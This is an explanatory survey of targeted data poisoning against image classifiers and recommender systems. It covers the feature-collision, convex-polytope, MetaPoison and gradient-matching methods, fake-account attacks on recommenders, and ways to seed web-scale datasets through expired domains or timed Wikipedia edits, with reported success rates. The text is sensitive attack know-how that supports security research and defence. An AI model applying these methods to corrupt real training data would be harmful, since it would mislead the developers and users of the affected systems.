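# Poisoning a small share of training data: targeted misclassification and manipulated recommendations

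## What is data poisoning, and what counts as a small share?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples but changes nothing else. The developers then train the system as usual, and it does something that the attacker wanted and they did not. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms.

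Two versions of the attack each aim at a single outcome. In one, an image classifier mislabels one picture the attacker chose. In the other, a recommender (the software that picks which products, videos or songs a person sees on a website) shows people an item the attacker chose. Researchers have reported both outcomes when the attacker controlled about one percent of the training data, and sometimes far less. But one percent can mean five pictures or ten thousand user accounts, depending on what is counted.

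### How a classifier learns

Suppose developers are building a program that sorts small photographs into frogs and ships. They start with a training set of several thousand photographs, each labeled "frog" or "ship" by a person or an automatic process. The program is a neural network, a long calculation that turns the pixels of a photograph into a probability for each label. A large number of adjustable values, called weights, determine the result.

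Training means adjusting those weights. For each photograph, the training software computes a loss, a single number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives the label "ship" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a ship, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The software then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The new weights are w − η∇ℓ(w), where w is the old weights, ℓ is the loss and η sets the size of the step. After many such steps, the network classifies nearly all of its training photographs correctly. Developers then test it on photographs that were not used in training, and the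 proportion it classifies correctly is its test accuracy.

Data poisoning works because all the training examples affect the same weights, so a picture of a ship can change how the network classifies a picture of a frog.

Just before its final step, the network has reduced each photograph to a list of numbers, called its features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, took these from the next-to-last layer; in one of the networks they attacked, the list has 2,048 entries. One can think of the features as coordinates that place frogs near other frogs and ships near other ships, even when the pixels differ a good deal. The final step then only has to draw a boundary between the two groups. Two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can still have almost the same features, and several attacks on classifiers work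 by deliberately creating such pairs.

Developers can train a network from scratch, starting with random values for all its weights, or they can fine-tune a network that has already been trained on a large collection by adapting it to new data. In the lightest form of fine-tuning, known in the literature as transfer learning, the features stay frozen and only the final step changes. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) describes transfer learning as fast becoming the most common way to use deep networks, because so few people can afford the data and computing needed to train from scratch.

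### Poisoning and adversarial examples

Suppose an attacker wants a trained network to classify a particular photograph of a frog as a ship. If the attacker can edit that photograph before the network sees it, they can shift its pixels by amounts too small for a human to notice, in directions that flip the label. The edited picture is called an adversarial example, and NIST classifies the technique as evasion. Evasion happens when the network is already in use, and it changes neither the training data nor the weights. In poisoning, the attacker leaves the frog photograph, called the target image, unchanged and alters other pictures in the training data, so that the network learns the mistake during training.

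The difference matters most where the attacker has no access to the input. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but it can send its own emails to people in the organisation whose mail trains the filter. An attacker faces the same problem with a face-recognition camera at a staffed security desk, because they cannot edit the images it captures.

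Poisoning is also harder than crafting an adversarial example, which targets a network that has already been trained. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, point out that the poisoner has to predict where the boundary between classes will lie after training, and that the poisons themselves will move it. How much the attacker knows therefore matters a lot. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's model, while in a black-box attack, the attacker develops the poisons on a substitute, usually a model trained on similar data, and hopes they will also work on the victim's.

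### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Attackers poison data for different purposes. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the system worse for everybody. NIST cites a 2008 attack on spam filters in which attackers put long runs of words from ordinary correspondence in their spam, so the filter began to throw out legitimate mail. Indiscriminate poisoning would make the frog-and-ship classifier worse at recognizing both frogs and ships, and its owners would probably notice the drop in test accuracy.

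A backdoor changes a model's output when the input contains a trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 work that NIST credits with the first backdoor poisoning attack, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained network then assigned any image with the patch to that class. This attack requires access to both the training data and the input that the trained network will classify.

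Targeted poisoning changes the output for one or a few chosen inputs, without using a trigger, and leaves other outputs unchanged. For example, a network might classify one photograph of a frog as a ship but still classify other frogs correctly. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count an attack as a success only if the network assigns the label the attacker chose. If that label was "ship", classifying the frog as a truck would not count. The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that pass such a test. When they train from scratch, Xu and colleagues repeat each attack on eight networks with different random starting values, because the same poisons can work on one network and fail on another.

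### Clean labels and scraped data

An attacker who also controls the labels can easily cause the misclassification by adding the target frog itself to the training set with the label "ship", which the network will memorise. Most research on targeted poisoning therefore assumes that somebody else labels the data correctly. A clean-label poison is a training example whose label a human checker would accept as correct. De Gaspari and colleagues, for example, describe an altered photograph of a boat that any observer would still call a boat. For the frog-and-ship attack, the poisons would be photographs of ships, labelled "ship", with slightly altered pixels.

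How clean a poisoned image must look is partly a matter of convention. Early methods only penalised visible changes, which De Gaspari and colleagues say did not guarantee in practice that an image would pass inspection. Later work sets a hard limit on how much any pixel may change.

Using clean labels limits what an attacker can do, but it doesn't require inside help. Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker could put the pictures online and wait for a data-collection program to scrape them (download them in bulk). NIST gives a similar example from computer security, where anyone can submit files to the platforms that gather malware samples, and antivirus software labels them.

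Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker doesn't have to rely on luck for a scraper to collect poisoned data. Datasets with billions of examples are too big to check by hand, and their publishers often distribute only a list of web addresses with captions, leaving users to download the pictures later. Some of the listed domains will have expired by then, and whoever buys one can serve new pictures from the old addresses, while the captions stay the same. By their calculation, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web, for 60 dollars. Text from Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Anyone can edit the site, and the official copies that developers download are made on a predictable schedule, so an edit made just before the copying reaches the dataset even if a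 moderator reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of that size, and they studied only whether bad data could get in, not what effect it would have.

### One percent of what?

The poisoned share is the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of training examples. Xu and colleagues write it as ε = |D_p| / |D_tr|, where D_p is the poisoned set and D_tr is the whole training set, and give 1% as a typical value. The share is hard to interpret without knowing which training set is in the denominator.

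Much of the research on images uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled. Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as frogs or ships. The training set has 50,000 photographs (5,000 per class), and the test set has 10,000. One percent of the training set is 500 photographs, but few fine-tuning experiments use the full set, so one percent of their training data is usually fewer than 500.

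| Training set | Examples | One percent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning set in Zhu and colleagues | 500 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning set in Xu and colleagues | 2,500 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, training from scratch | 50,000 | 500 |
| LAION-400M | about 400 million | about 4 million |

The percentage of data poisoned depends on which data are counted. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, then fine-tuned them on 500 others, 50 from each class. They used five poisoned photographs of ships to make the networks classify one frog as a ship. Five is 1% of the fine-tuning set, a tenth of the number of ships in that set, and about 0.01% of all the photographs used in both stages. Each figure is correct, but each gives a different idea of how much the attacker had to do. The same percentage can also represent very different numbers of images, since 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 40,000 pictures.

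### Recommenders

A recommender works from a table in which each row is a user, each column is an item, and each cell records what that user did with that item, such as rating, clicking on or buying it. Most cells are empty because each user tries only a small fraction of a large catalogue. Collaborative filtering fills the gaps using patterns in what many users viewed, bought or rated. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe two basic approaches in *IndirectAD*. A user-based system finds people whose rows resemble yours and suggests what they liked, while an item-based system finds items similar to the ones you already chose. If Ana and Ben both bought a tent and a camping stove, and Ana also bought a lantern, a user-based system will offer Ben the lantern. The software ranks the candidate items for each person and displays the N highest-ranked, called the top-N list. *IndirectAD* uses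 an N of 20.

An outsider can add data to this table by opening an account. A fake user is an account used to change recommendations. It might buy the tent, the stove and the attacker's own brand of torch, which would give the recommender one more customer "similar" to Ben who appears to like that torch. Older papers call this a shilling attack. Some recommenders rely on which items people view in the same session, so fake views can influence them too. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) also uses "poisoning" for interference with the gradients during training, but a person with a few fake accounts can change only the data.

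The distinctions from image classification apply fairly well to recommender systems. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) separates poisoning, which happens at training time, from profile pollution, which tampers with a genuine user's record at test time. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) separates attacks that degrade recommendations for all users from attacks on a chosen target item. An attacker may want to promote or demote the target item. Demotion needs no special technique, because the attacker can promote other items until the target drops off the list.

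The usual measure of success is the hit ratio, the fraction of genuine users whose recommendation list contains the target item. With lists of 20,

HR@20 = (genuine users who get the target item in their top 20) ÷ (genuine users evaluated).

If 60 out of 6,000 people see the item, the hit ratio is 1%. A popular item may have a sizable hit ratio even without an attack, so the figure is informative only when compared with that baseline. The hit ratio also ignores position within the list, and Mao and colleagues report other measures that give more weight to places near the top.

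In attacks on recommender systems, the poisoned share usually counts users. Mao and colleagues divide the number of fake users by the number of legitimate users, and *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) does the same. This slightly overstates the share of the final training set, which includes the fake users too, so 5% by their count is 4.8% of all users. The size of the dataset matters much more. On a platform with a million users, 1% means 10,000 accounts and 0.05% means 500. MovieLens 1M, a public set of film ratings that researchers often use, has about 6,000 users, so 0.05% of it is three accounts. Mao and colleagues went no lower because 0.01% would have been less than one user. The share of users can also differ from the share of activity, because a fake account may be much more or less active than a real one.

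### What the two cases have in common

In both targeted misclassification and manipulated recommendations, strangers supply the training data and the attacker wants one specific result. Aggregate measures of quality are poor at revealing such attacks. In one set of experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, which used one poison per attack, test accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at worst, so a developer watching only accuracy would have no reason to suspect anything. The same reasoning applies slightly less well to recommenders. A new item in a list of twenty leaves most of the list unchanged, but *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* found that items correlated with the target tend to rise along with it.

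Recommenders and image classifiers train on different kinds of data. Somebody can check a photograph's label against the picture, but there is nothing to check a recorded click against, and anybody who can open an account can produce one. An image dataset also tends to stay fixed once a developer has downloaded it, so the attacker gets one chance, before training, and may never learn whether it worked. Commercial recommenders keep learning from new behaviour, so an attacker can click for a week, look at what the site now recommends, and adjust. The platform can also respond before each update by limiting registrations, looking for bots and deleting suspicious accounts. Mao and colleagues caution that needing fewer accounts does not remove any of these obstacles.

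## How can a few correctly labelled images change the class of another?

Suppose an attacker can alter five photographs of ships and wants a network to label one particular image of a frog "ship". Before training starts, the attacker needs a way to predict how changing a ship's pixels will change the trained network and, in turn, its output for the frog.

### Two nested optimisations

Let D be the clean training data, P the poisons and t the target image. Training on D and P together gives weights that depend on the poisons:

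w*(P) = the weights w that minimise the average of ℓ(x, y; w) over all examples (x, y) in D ∪ P

The attacker looks for the poisons that make the trained network as confident as possible in the wrong answer:

P* = the poisons P that minimise ℓ(t, "ship"; w*(P))

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) write the problem in this form and call the quantity in the second line the adversarial loss, or more plainly, the attacker's loss. It is the loss the network would have on the frog if "ship" were the right label. A common limit on the poisons is that no colour value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

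One optimisation sits inside the other, so the attacker has to train a network to test each set of poisons. Trial and error is hopeless, since even five CIFAR-10 photographs contain 15,360 colour values. Developers normally adjust that many numbers using the gradient, which here would give the effect of each colour value on the attacker's loss. But as Xu and colleagues point out, the poisons affect that loss only through the finished weights. To compute the gradient, the attacker has to trace the effect of every colour value through every step of training. Researchers have done this for simple models such as logistic regression, but *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) calls it intractable for deep networks.

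That verdict is now a little out of date. The main obstacle was memory, because the standard method stores the result of every operation in the training run, which takes terabytes even for a toy network that reads handwritten digits. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, save only a few snapshots of the run and repeat parts of the training to recover the rest, which gives them exact gradients for models with billions of weights. With ordinary training procedures, though, the gradients were often infinite and generally useless for optimization. The researchers first had to change the training, for example by widening the network and scaling down its final output. They then used the gradients for indiscriminate poisoning and cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. An outside attacker doesn't control how the victim sets up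 training, so it isn't clear how much of this carries over to getting one chosen image misclassified.

An exact solution for one training run may also fail on another, because the victim's network starts from random weights and sees the photographs in a random order, and the attacker knows neither. Huang and colleagues found that poisons optimised against a single network at a single stage of training overfitted to that network and failed on new ones. A rough solution that works for most of the runs the victim might carry out is therefore more useful to the attacker. All the practical attacks replace the nested problem with an easier one.

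### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues removed the inner problem by choosing a victim who fine-tunes only the final layer of an existing network. This training doesn't change the features the network computes for an image, so an attacker who has the same network can compute them in advance.

The attacker picks an ordinary photograph of a ship, known as the base image b, and solves

p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

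Here f(x) is the list of features of image x, and ‖·‖² is a squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between entries. The term ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² is small when the poison x has almost the same features as the frog t. The term ‖x − b‖² compares pixels and is small when the poison still looks like the original ship b, so that a human checker will label it "ship". The number β sets the balance between the two terms. If β is too large, the result is just the ship again, and if it is too small, frog-like patterns start to show.

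To solve this, the attacker starts with x = b and repeats two steps. The first moves the pixels a little in the direction that brings the features closer to the frog's. The second replaces the result, x̂, with (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ), a weighted average of x̂ and the original ship, where λ is the step size. In their experiment with photographs of dogs and fish, Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds or once the two feature lists were less than 3 units apart. They took that threshold from the smallest distance between any two photographs in the training set.

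An image can be almost identical to a ship in its pixels and to a frog in its features because the features are a complicated function of thousands of pixel values. Many tiny pixel changes, all chosen to push the features in the same direction, can together change them a lot. Adversarial examples exploit the same weakness. A network trained only on clean data would classify this poison image as a frog.

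The poison, however, is labelled "ship", so during retraining it counts as a mistake that the software has to correct. With the features frozen, only the final boundary can move, and it turns until the poison falls on the ship side. The frog has nearly the same features, so it usually ends up on the ship side too. No training example prevents this, because the frog isn't in the training set. Shafahi and colleagues found that adding one poison image rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first pass through the data.

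### Surrounding the target

Feature collision only brings the poison close to the target, so a boundary can still pass between them even when the poison is the closest training example. The gap gets wider when the attacker doesn't have the victim's network, because a poison that nearly matches the frog in a substitute network's features may be further from it in the victim's. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the optimiser often adds traces of the target to the poison, because it is trying to match hundreds or thousands of features one by one. When they poisoned photographs of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, the fish's tail was visible in one photograph and nearly the whole fish in another.

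Their alternative is to place several poisons around the target instead of one on top of it. It rests on a small result about linear classifiers, meaning classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the features, add a constant, and choose a label according to the score. Their Proposition 1 states that these two conditions are equivalent:

1. Every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" also labels the target "ship".
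2. The target's features are a convex combination of the poisons' features. That is, f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + … + cₖf(pₖ), where no c is negative and they add up to 1.

A convex combination is a weighted average. All the weighted averages of two points form the line segment between them, and those of three points form a triangle. More points give a solid shape called a convex polytope, which gives the attack its name.

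Take an example with only two features. One poison has the features (0, 2), another has (4, 2), and the target frog has (1, 2). The frog lies on the segment between the poisons, since

0.75 × (0, 2) + 0.25 × (4, 2) = (1, 2)

Suppose that a positive score means "ship", and that after training the classifier scores the poisons 0.4 and 0.8. Because the classifier is linear, the score of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the scores. The frog's score is therefore 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is positive, so the classifier labels the frog a ship. The attack works on any linear classifier that labels both poisons correctly, so the attacker didn't need to know which one the victim would end up with.

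Without the poison at (4, 2), a vertical boundary where the first feature equals 0.5 separates the frog from the poison at (0, 2), even though they are only one unit apart. Adding another close poison may not help. If the attacker adds one at (1, 1), also one unit from the frog, the victim's classifier can use the line where the two features add up to 2.5. Both poisons fall below it, with sums of 2, and the frog lies above it, with a sum of 3. The poison at (4, 2) is three units from the frog, but it works because the frog lies directly between it and the poison at (0, 2), so no straight line can separate the frog from both poisons.

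In general, if the target is a weighted average of the poisons and every poison scores above zero, the target's score is an average of positive numbers, so it is positive too. With ten classes instead of two, the same argument applies to the difference between the "ship" score and each other class's score. The guarantee fails if the target lies outside the polytope. Let u be the point of the polytope closest to the target, and draw a boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line joining them. No poison can lie on the target's side. If one did, moving from u a short way towards it would stay inside the polytope and get closer to the target, which contradicts u being the closest point. So this boundary labels every poison "ship" and the target "frog".

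To build such poisons, Zhu and colleagues minimise the distance between the target's features and the best weighted average of the poisons' features:

minimise ‖f(t) − Σⱼ cⱼ f(pⱼ)‖² / ‖f(t)‖²

The attack adds this quantity up over as many as 18 substitute networks. The weights c can differ between networks, so the frog can lie in a different part of the polytope in each. The attack alternates between finding the best weights for the current poisons and taking one gradient step on the pixels, and after each step it cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Throughout, it also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the substitute networks, to get the effect of many more networks with little extra computation.

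In practice the guarantee is only approximate. Five points span at most four dimensions, while a real feature list has hundreds or thousands of entries, so the target will rarely lie exactly inside the polytope. Being close can be enough, because a boundary that separates the target from the polytope would have to pass through the narrow gap between them. Zhu and colleagues argue that the polytope also works better than a collision when the victim's features differ from the substitutes'. The target can land near any point of the polytope, a bigger region than the neighbourhood of a single poison.

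### What happens when the features can change

Both methods depend on the network's features staying as they were when the attacker made the poison. If the victim retrains the whole network, training can also fit the altered ship's label by adjusting the earlier layers until the image has ship-like features again.

Shafahi and colleagues poisoned a frog image so that its features nearly matched those of a target airplane, then retrained every layer of the network. The final decision boundary hardly turned. The poison's features moved back among those of the other frogs, while the target's stayed among those of the other airplanes. The poison had exploited an imperfection in the early layers, and training on it with its correct label repaired that imperfection. Shafahi and colleagues described the objectives of poison generation and network training as "mutually opposed".

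To get round this, they blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, 30% target and 70% base, so that the poisons shared something with the target that training couldn't easily remove. They used about 50 poisons made from different base images, so the network would need features that distinguish the target from 50 varied pictures that each contain a bit of it. In successful attacks the target's features moved into the poisons' class, while the final boundary turned by only fractions of a degree. When only the last layer is trained, it is the boundary that moves past the target. Zhu and colleagues instead built polytopes around the target at several depths of the network at once, because a polytope in the last layer alone almost never survived full retraining.

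Those victims still began with a trained network. A victim that trains from scratch starts with random features, so the attacker has no learned features to match. The features it later learns depend on its random starting weights and the whole training set, including the poisons. When Geiping and colleagues used the feature-collision objective against an 18-layer network trained from scratch, it succeeded in just over 1% of attempts.

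This explains why fine-tuning only the last layer is much easier to attack. The attacker can often download the same feature extractor the victim will use. The victim then trains only a linear classifier, so the geometry of Proposition 1 applies, and the network can't change its features to separate the poison from the target. Training from scratch removes all of these advantages, so an attack on it has to account for the training process itself.

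### Looking ahead a few steps

Huang and colleagues return to the nested problem but replace the full training run with a very short one. Their method, MetaPoison, trains a partly trained network for two more steps on data that include the current poisons, then measures the attacker's loss. Two steps are few enough to compute how each pixel affects that loss, so the software can adjust the pixels to lower it. It repeats this 60 times, averaging over 24 networks at different stages of training. When a network reaches the end of its training schedule, the software resets it to new random weights. The aim is to find poisons that push the victim's weights in the attacker's direction, whatever point training has reached.

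Huang and colleagues defend looking only two steps ahead in a training run of perhaps 100,000. They argue that most of the useful gradient comes from the first few steps, that numerical errors build up over longer stretches, and that a short look ahead makes it harder to overfit the poisons to one particular run.

How the resulting poisons work is hard to describe. When the researchers plotted features for a successful attack on a fine-tuned network, the target had crossed to the poisons' side after fine-tuning, even though the poisons neither overlapped with the target nor sat among the images of its class. The method can also give the target a label other than the poisons' own. For example, people could alter photographs of themselves so that a face-recognition system trained on those photographs later fails to identify them.

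The drawback is the amount of computation, which Geiping and colleagues put at nearly 9,000 passes through the training data, including those needed to prepare the 24 networks.

### Matching gradients

A copy of the frog labelled "ship" would change the weights through the gradient of its loss,

g_adv = ∇ℓ(t, "ship"; w),

and each step against that gradient would lower the attacker's loss. Clean labels rule out such a copy. But a training example affects the weights only through its gradient. If a group of correctly labelled ships happened to produce the same gradient as the mislabelled frog, training on them would have the same effect. Geiping and colleagues alter the ships until their gradient is close to that.

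An exact match throughout training isn't feasible, because the length of the gradient varies enormously between the early and late stages. They match the direction instead. Let g_P be the sum of the gradients of the poisons, each with its correct label. The attacker minimises

B = 1 − (g_adv · g_P) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_P‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so a B of zero means they are perfectly aligned.

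To see why this works, consider one ordinary training step of size η, taken against the gradient g of the training loss. If the step is small, the attacker's loss changes by approximately

−η (g_adv · g)

For a small enough step, the attacker's loss falls whenever the angle between its gradient and the training loss gradient is less than 90 degrees. For example, if both gradients have length 1, the cosine of the angle is 0.6 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the attacker's loss falls by about 0.06. The developer trains the model as usual to classify ships correctly, and each step also moves the weights towards classifying the frog as a ship.

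Geiping and colleagues formalise this in a proposition. If the steps are small enough and the alignment stays above some positive amount, the attacker's loss falls at every step and its gradient shrinks towards zero. This shows only that the loss eventually levels off, and it may still be high when it does. The bigger assumption is that the alignment lasts. It has to hold for the gradient of the whole training set, clean photographs included, at all the weights the victim's network passes through. The attacker optimises the alignment for the poisons alone, at a single set of weights from a network already trained on clean data.

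Geiping and colleagues measured whether the alignment lasts by tracking it throughout the training of an 18-layer network. On clean data, the cosine was positive at first but turned negative, so normal training was then pushing the target away from the attacker's label. On the poisoned data, it stayed positive to the end, so training kept pushing the target towards that label.

The attacker takes one trained network, chooses some training photographs of ships and gives them random changes within the permitted limit. The software then improves those changes over 250 steps. At each step it randomly shifts, crops or flips the photographs, because developers often do the same during training and the poison must still work when they do. The attacker runs the procedure eight times, starting from different random changes each time, and keeps the set with the lowest B.

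Because B uses the weights of every layer, the method doesn't depend on the features staying fixed. It also takes little compute, since each step involves only the poisons and needs no trial training. Geiping and colleagues report that the method takes less than four hours on a graphics processor for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. Gradient matching and feature collision remain standard test cases. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned data, uses both as representative attacks, along with bullseye polytope, a successor to the convex polytope attack.

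### Why a small share can be enough

The 500 poisoned images can change the frog's class despite the 49,500 clean photographs because most of the clean ones have almost no effect on how the model classifies that frog.

A few poisons can change the class of another image partly because photographs the network already classifies well have very little effect on the weights. With the logarithmic loss used in most classifiers, an example pushes up the score of its own label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. The push is 0.01 for a photograph at p = 0.99 and 0.9 for a poison that the network gets wrong at p = 0.1, so one such poison has as much effect on its label's score as 90 well-classified photographs. This is consistent with the feature-collision experiment, in which the boundary turned rapidly during the first pass, when the poison was still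 on the wrong side.

The well-classified photographs affect training again only if a change in the weights begins to spoil their own classification. Changing the answer for one frog does this mainly to photographs with similar features. It has little effect on pictures of trucks and horses, or on most other frogs. If, for illustration, 300 clean photographs are similar enough to the target to be disturbed, the attacker's 500 poisons compete with those 300 rather than with 49,500.

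The same point can be put as a balance of gradients. Training settles when the average gradient over all the data is zero. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, this requires

(1 − ε) g_clean + ε g_poison = 0,

where g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the clean photographs and the poisons at the final weights. At ε = 1%, the poisons' average gradient has to be 99 times as long as that of the clean data. This is a hard condition to meet if the weights the attacker is aiming for would ruin the classification of many clean photographs, because g_clean would then be large. It is much easier if those weights change the answer for a single frog and little else.

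Xu and colleagues use a theorem that makes this relationship precise. For any set of weights at which the model mislabels the target, the theorem gives a minimum poisoned share. This minimum grows with the component of the clean data's gradient along those weights, and is zero if that component is zero or negative. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so an attacker who poisons more than the minimum may still fail. The original result covers linear models with two classes, and they extend it to networks with more than two classes.

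An unusual target should be easier to attack because fewer clean examples lie nearby to keep the classifier from changing its label. Shafahi and colleagues chose outliers for this reason, and their attacks on outlying airplanes succeeded more often than attacks on random ones. They add that a target close to the decision boundary requires a smaller change in the classifier.

The attack works only if the network learns the poisons. If training treated five odd-looking ships as noise and left them misclassified, the attack would fail and Proposition 1 would not apply, since it covers only classifiers that label the poisons correctly. Modern networks rarely fail to learn a training example. In the dog-and-fish experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples. With more weights than examples and no duplicate images, there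 is always a set of weights that fits every example, and training found one each time. Larger networks trained from scratch can fit even arbitrary labels. Zhu and colleagues note that accuracy on new photographs often keeps improving after the network has fitted its training set, so a sensible developer has good reason to keep training until the poisons fit too.

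## What did experiments with about one percent of poisoned data find?

The best-known success rates for targeted poisoning of image classifiers come from four papers written between 2018 and 2020. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and W. Ronny Huang co-wrote all four, so the papers are closer to one research programme than to four independent confirmations. The attacked networks are small by current standards, and Xu and colleagues re-examined attacks of this kind in 2026.

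The experiments differ mainly in how much of the network the victim retrains, what the attacker knows about the network, and how much the attacker may change each pixel.

### One poison and one retrained layer

Shafahi and colleagues first tested the case most favorable to the attacker. The victim retrained only the final layer of InceptionV3, a widely used pretrained network, to tell dogs from fish. The training set held 900 photographs of each animal and one poisoned image, so the poisoned share was 1 in 1,801, or about 0.06%. The attacker knew the network and its weights but not the victim's training photographs.

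The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each of which targeted a different photograph. The poisoned networks gave the wrong label a median probability of 99.6%. An earlier attack by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Neither limiting the change in each colour value to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255 nor adding cats as a third class changed the result.

Shafahi and colleagues warn that the attack may not succeed 100% of the time on other tasks, even when the victim retrains only the final layer, because the final layer in their experiment had enough weights to fit every training example.

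The attack became much harder when the victim retrained every layer. The test used a small CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of 74.5%. It was first trained on the clean photographs, then for ten more passes with the poisons added. One poison wasn't enough, but about 60% of attempts to get a bird labelled "dog" succeeded with 50 poisons (about 0.1% of the training set), each overlaid with a copy of the target at 30% opacity.

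The researchers varied the number of poisons from 1 to 70, with 30 random trials at each setting. The success rate rose as they added poisons and fell when they made the copy of the target fainter. When they tried to get airplanes labelled "frog", they succeeded with 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had been least sure about.

These poisons depart slightly from the idea of a clean label because the copy of the target can be visible. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the copy is often hard to spot at 30% opacity but noticeable at 50%. Shafahi and colleagues thought a checker who didn't know the target and didn't see all the poisons side by side would probably miss them.

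### Five ships in five hundred

Zhu and colleagues claim that an attacker can succeed more than half the time by poisoning 1% of the training data. Their main change was to deny the attacker access to the victim's network.

The experiment put five poisoned photographs of ships among the 500 used to fine-tune models that had already trained on 48,000 other photographs from CIFAR-10. Fifty photographs of frogs were used as targets, one at a time, and none of them appeared in either training set. The attacker always started from the same five ships and could change each colour value by at most 0.1. If the values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about 25 on the scale of 0 to 255, a looser limit than the 8 or 16 that later experiments allowed.

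The victim networks had eight different architectures, or arrangements of layers. To make the poisons, the attacker used 18 substitute networks, three from each of six architectures. Six of the victims shared an architecture with some of the substitutes but had started from different random weights. The other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, had architectures that none of the substitutes used. In this first test, the substitutes and victims had trained on the same 48,000 photographs, so the attacker lacked the victim's network but had most of its data.

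When only the victims' final layers were retrained, the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with poisons, succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight. Feature collision, which is designed to put every poison on top of the target, did not exceed 50% against any of them with the same substitutes and number of poisons.

The paper's abstract gives the result as "over 50%", while the text gives it only as above or close to 50% in most cases. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since each rate comes from 50 targets and a rate near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that every attempt used the same pair of classes and the same five ships.

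The 1% is the poisoned share of the fine-tuning photographs only. The share falls to about 0.01% if we count all 48,500 photographs each victim model was trained on, but that figure makes the attack seem more impressive than it was, because the layers trained on the other 48,000 stayed frozen during fine-tuning.

To make the attack harder, Zhu and colleagues then trained a new set of 12 substitutes, from only four architectures, on half of the pre-training photographs, and trained some of the victims entirely on the other half. The attack still worked on some victims whose architecture the attacker had never used. It worked better against large networks, such as DenseNet121, than against small ones, such as MobileNetV2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because large networks fit their training data more closely. An attacker might therefore succeed without the victim's own data, although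 both halves came from CIFAR-10, so the attacker still had thousands of photographs of the same kind, with the same ten labels.

When all layers of the victim models were fine-tuned, attacks that built polytopes only in the last layer almost never worked. They failed every time against ResNet50, even though the attacker's substitute models included that architecture. Building polytopes at several depths raised the success rate above 60% for every victim whose architecture was among the substitutes, but GoogLeNet, which differed more from them, remained very hard to attack.

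Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) at the University of California, Santa Barbara, independently tested the polytope attack and improved it in *Bullseye Polytope*. They point out that the original method stops improving the poisons as soon as the target is inside the polytope. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between the substitutes and the victim can put it outside. Their version gives each of the k poisons a fixed weight of 1/k in the weighted average, so that the target sits near the centre. They report that this raised the success rate by 7.44% on average when the victim retrained only the last layer and by 26.75% when it retrained everything. It also removed the slowest step, and the new method was roughly ten times as fast as the original, which had needed about 17 hours on a graphics processor to make five poisons.

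In all these experiments, the attacker has to know the exact target picture in advance, but a real camera would rarely take the same picture twice. To address this weakness, Aghakhani and colleagues made poisons from several photographs of one object and tested the victim on photographs of that object that the attacker hadn't used. They again retrained only the last layer. The attack succeeded on 49.56% of the unused photographs, an improvement of over 16% on poisons made from a single photograph.

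### Networks trained from scratch

In 2020 Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison, the method that looks two training steps ahead. They first repeated, as closely as they could, the experiment in which Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a trained CIFAR-10 network. MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 photographs (0.05%), without the faint copy of the target that feature collision needed.

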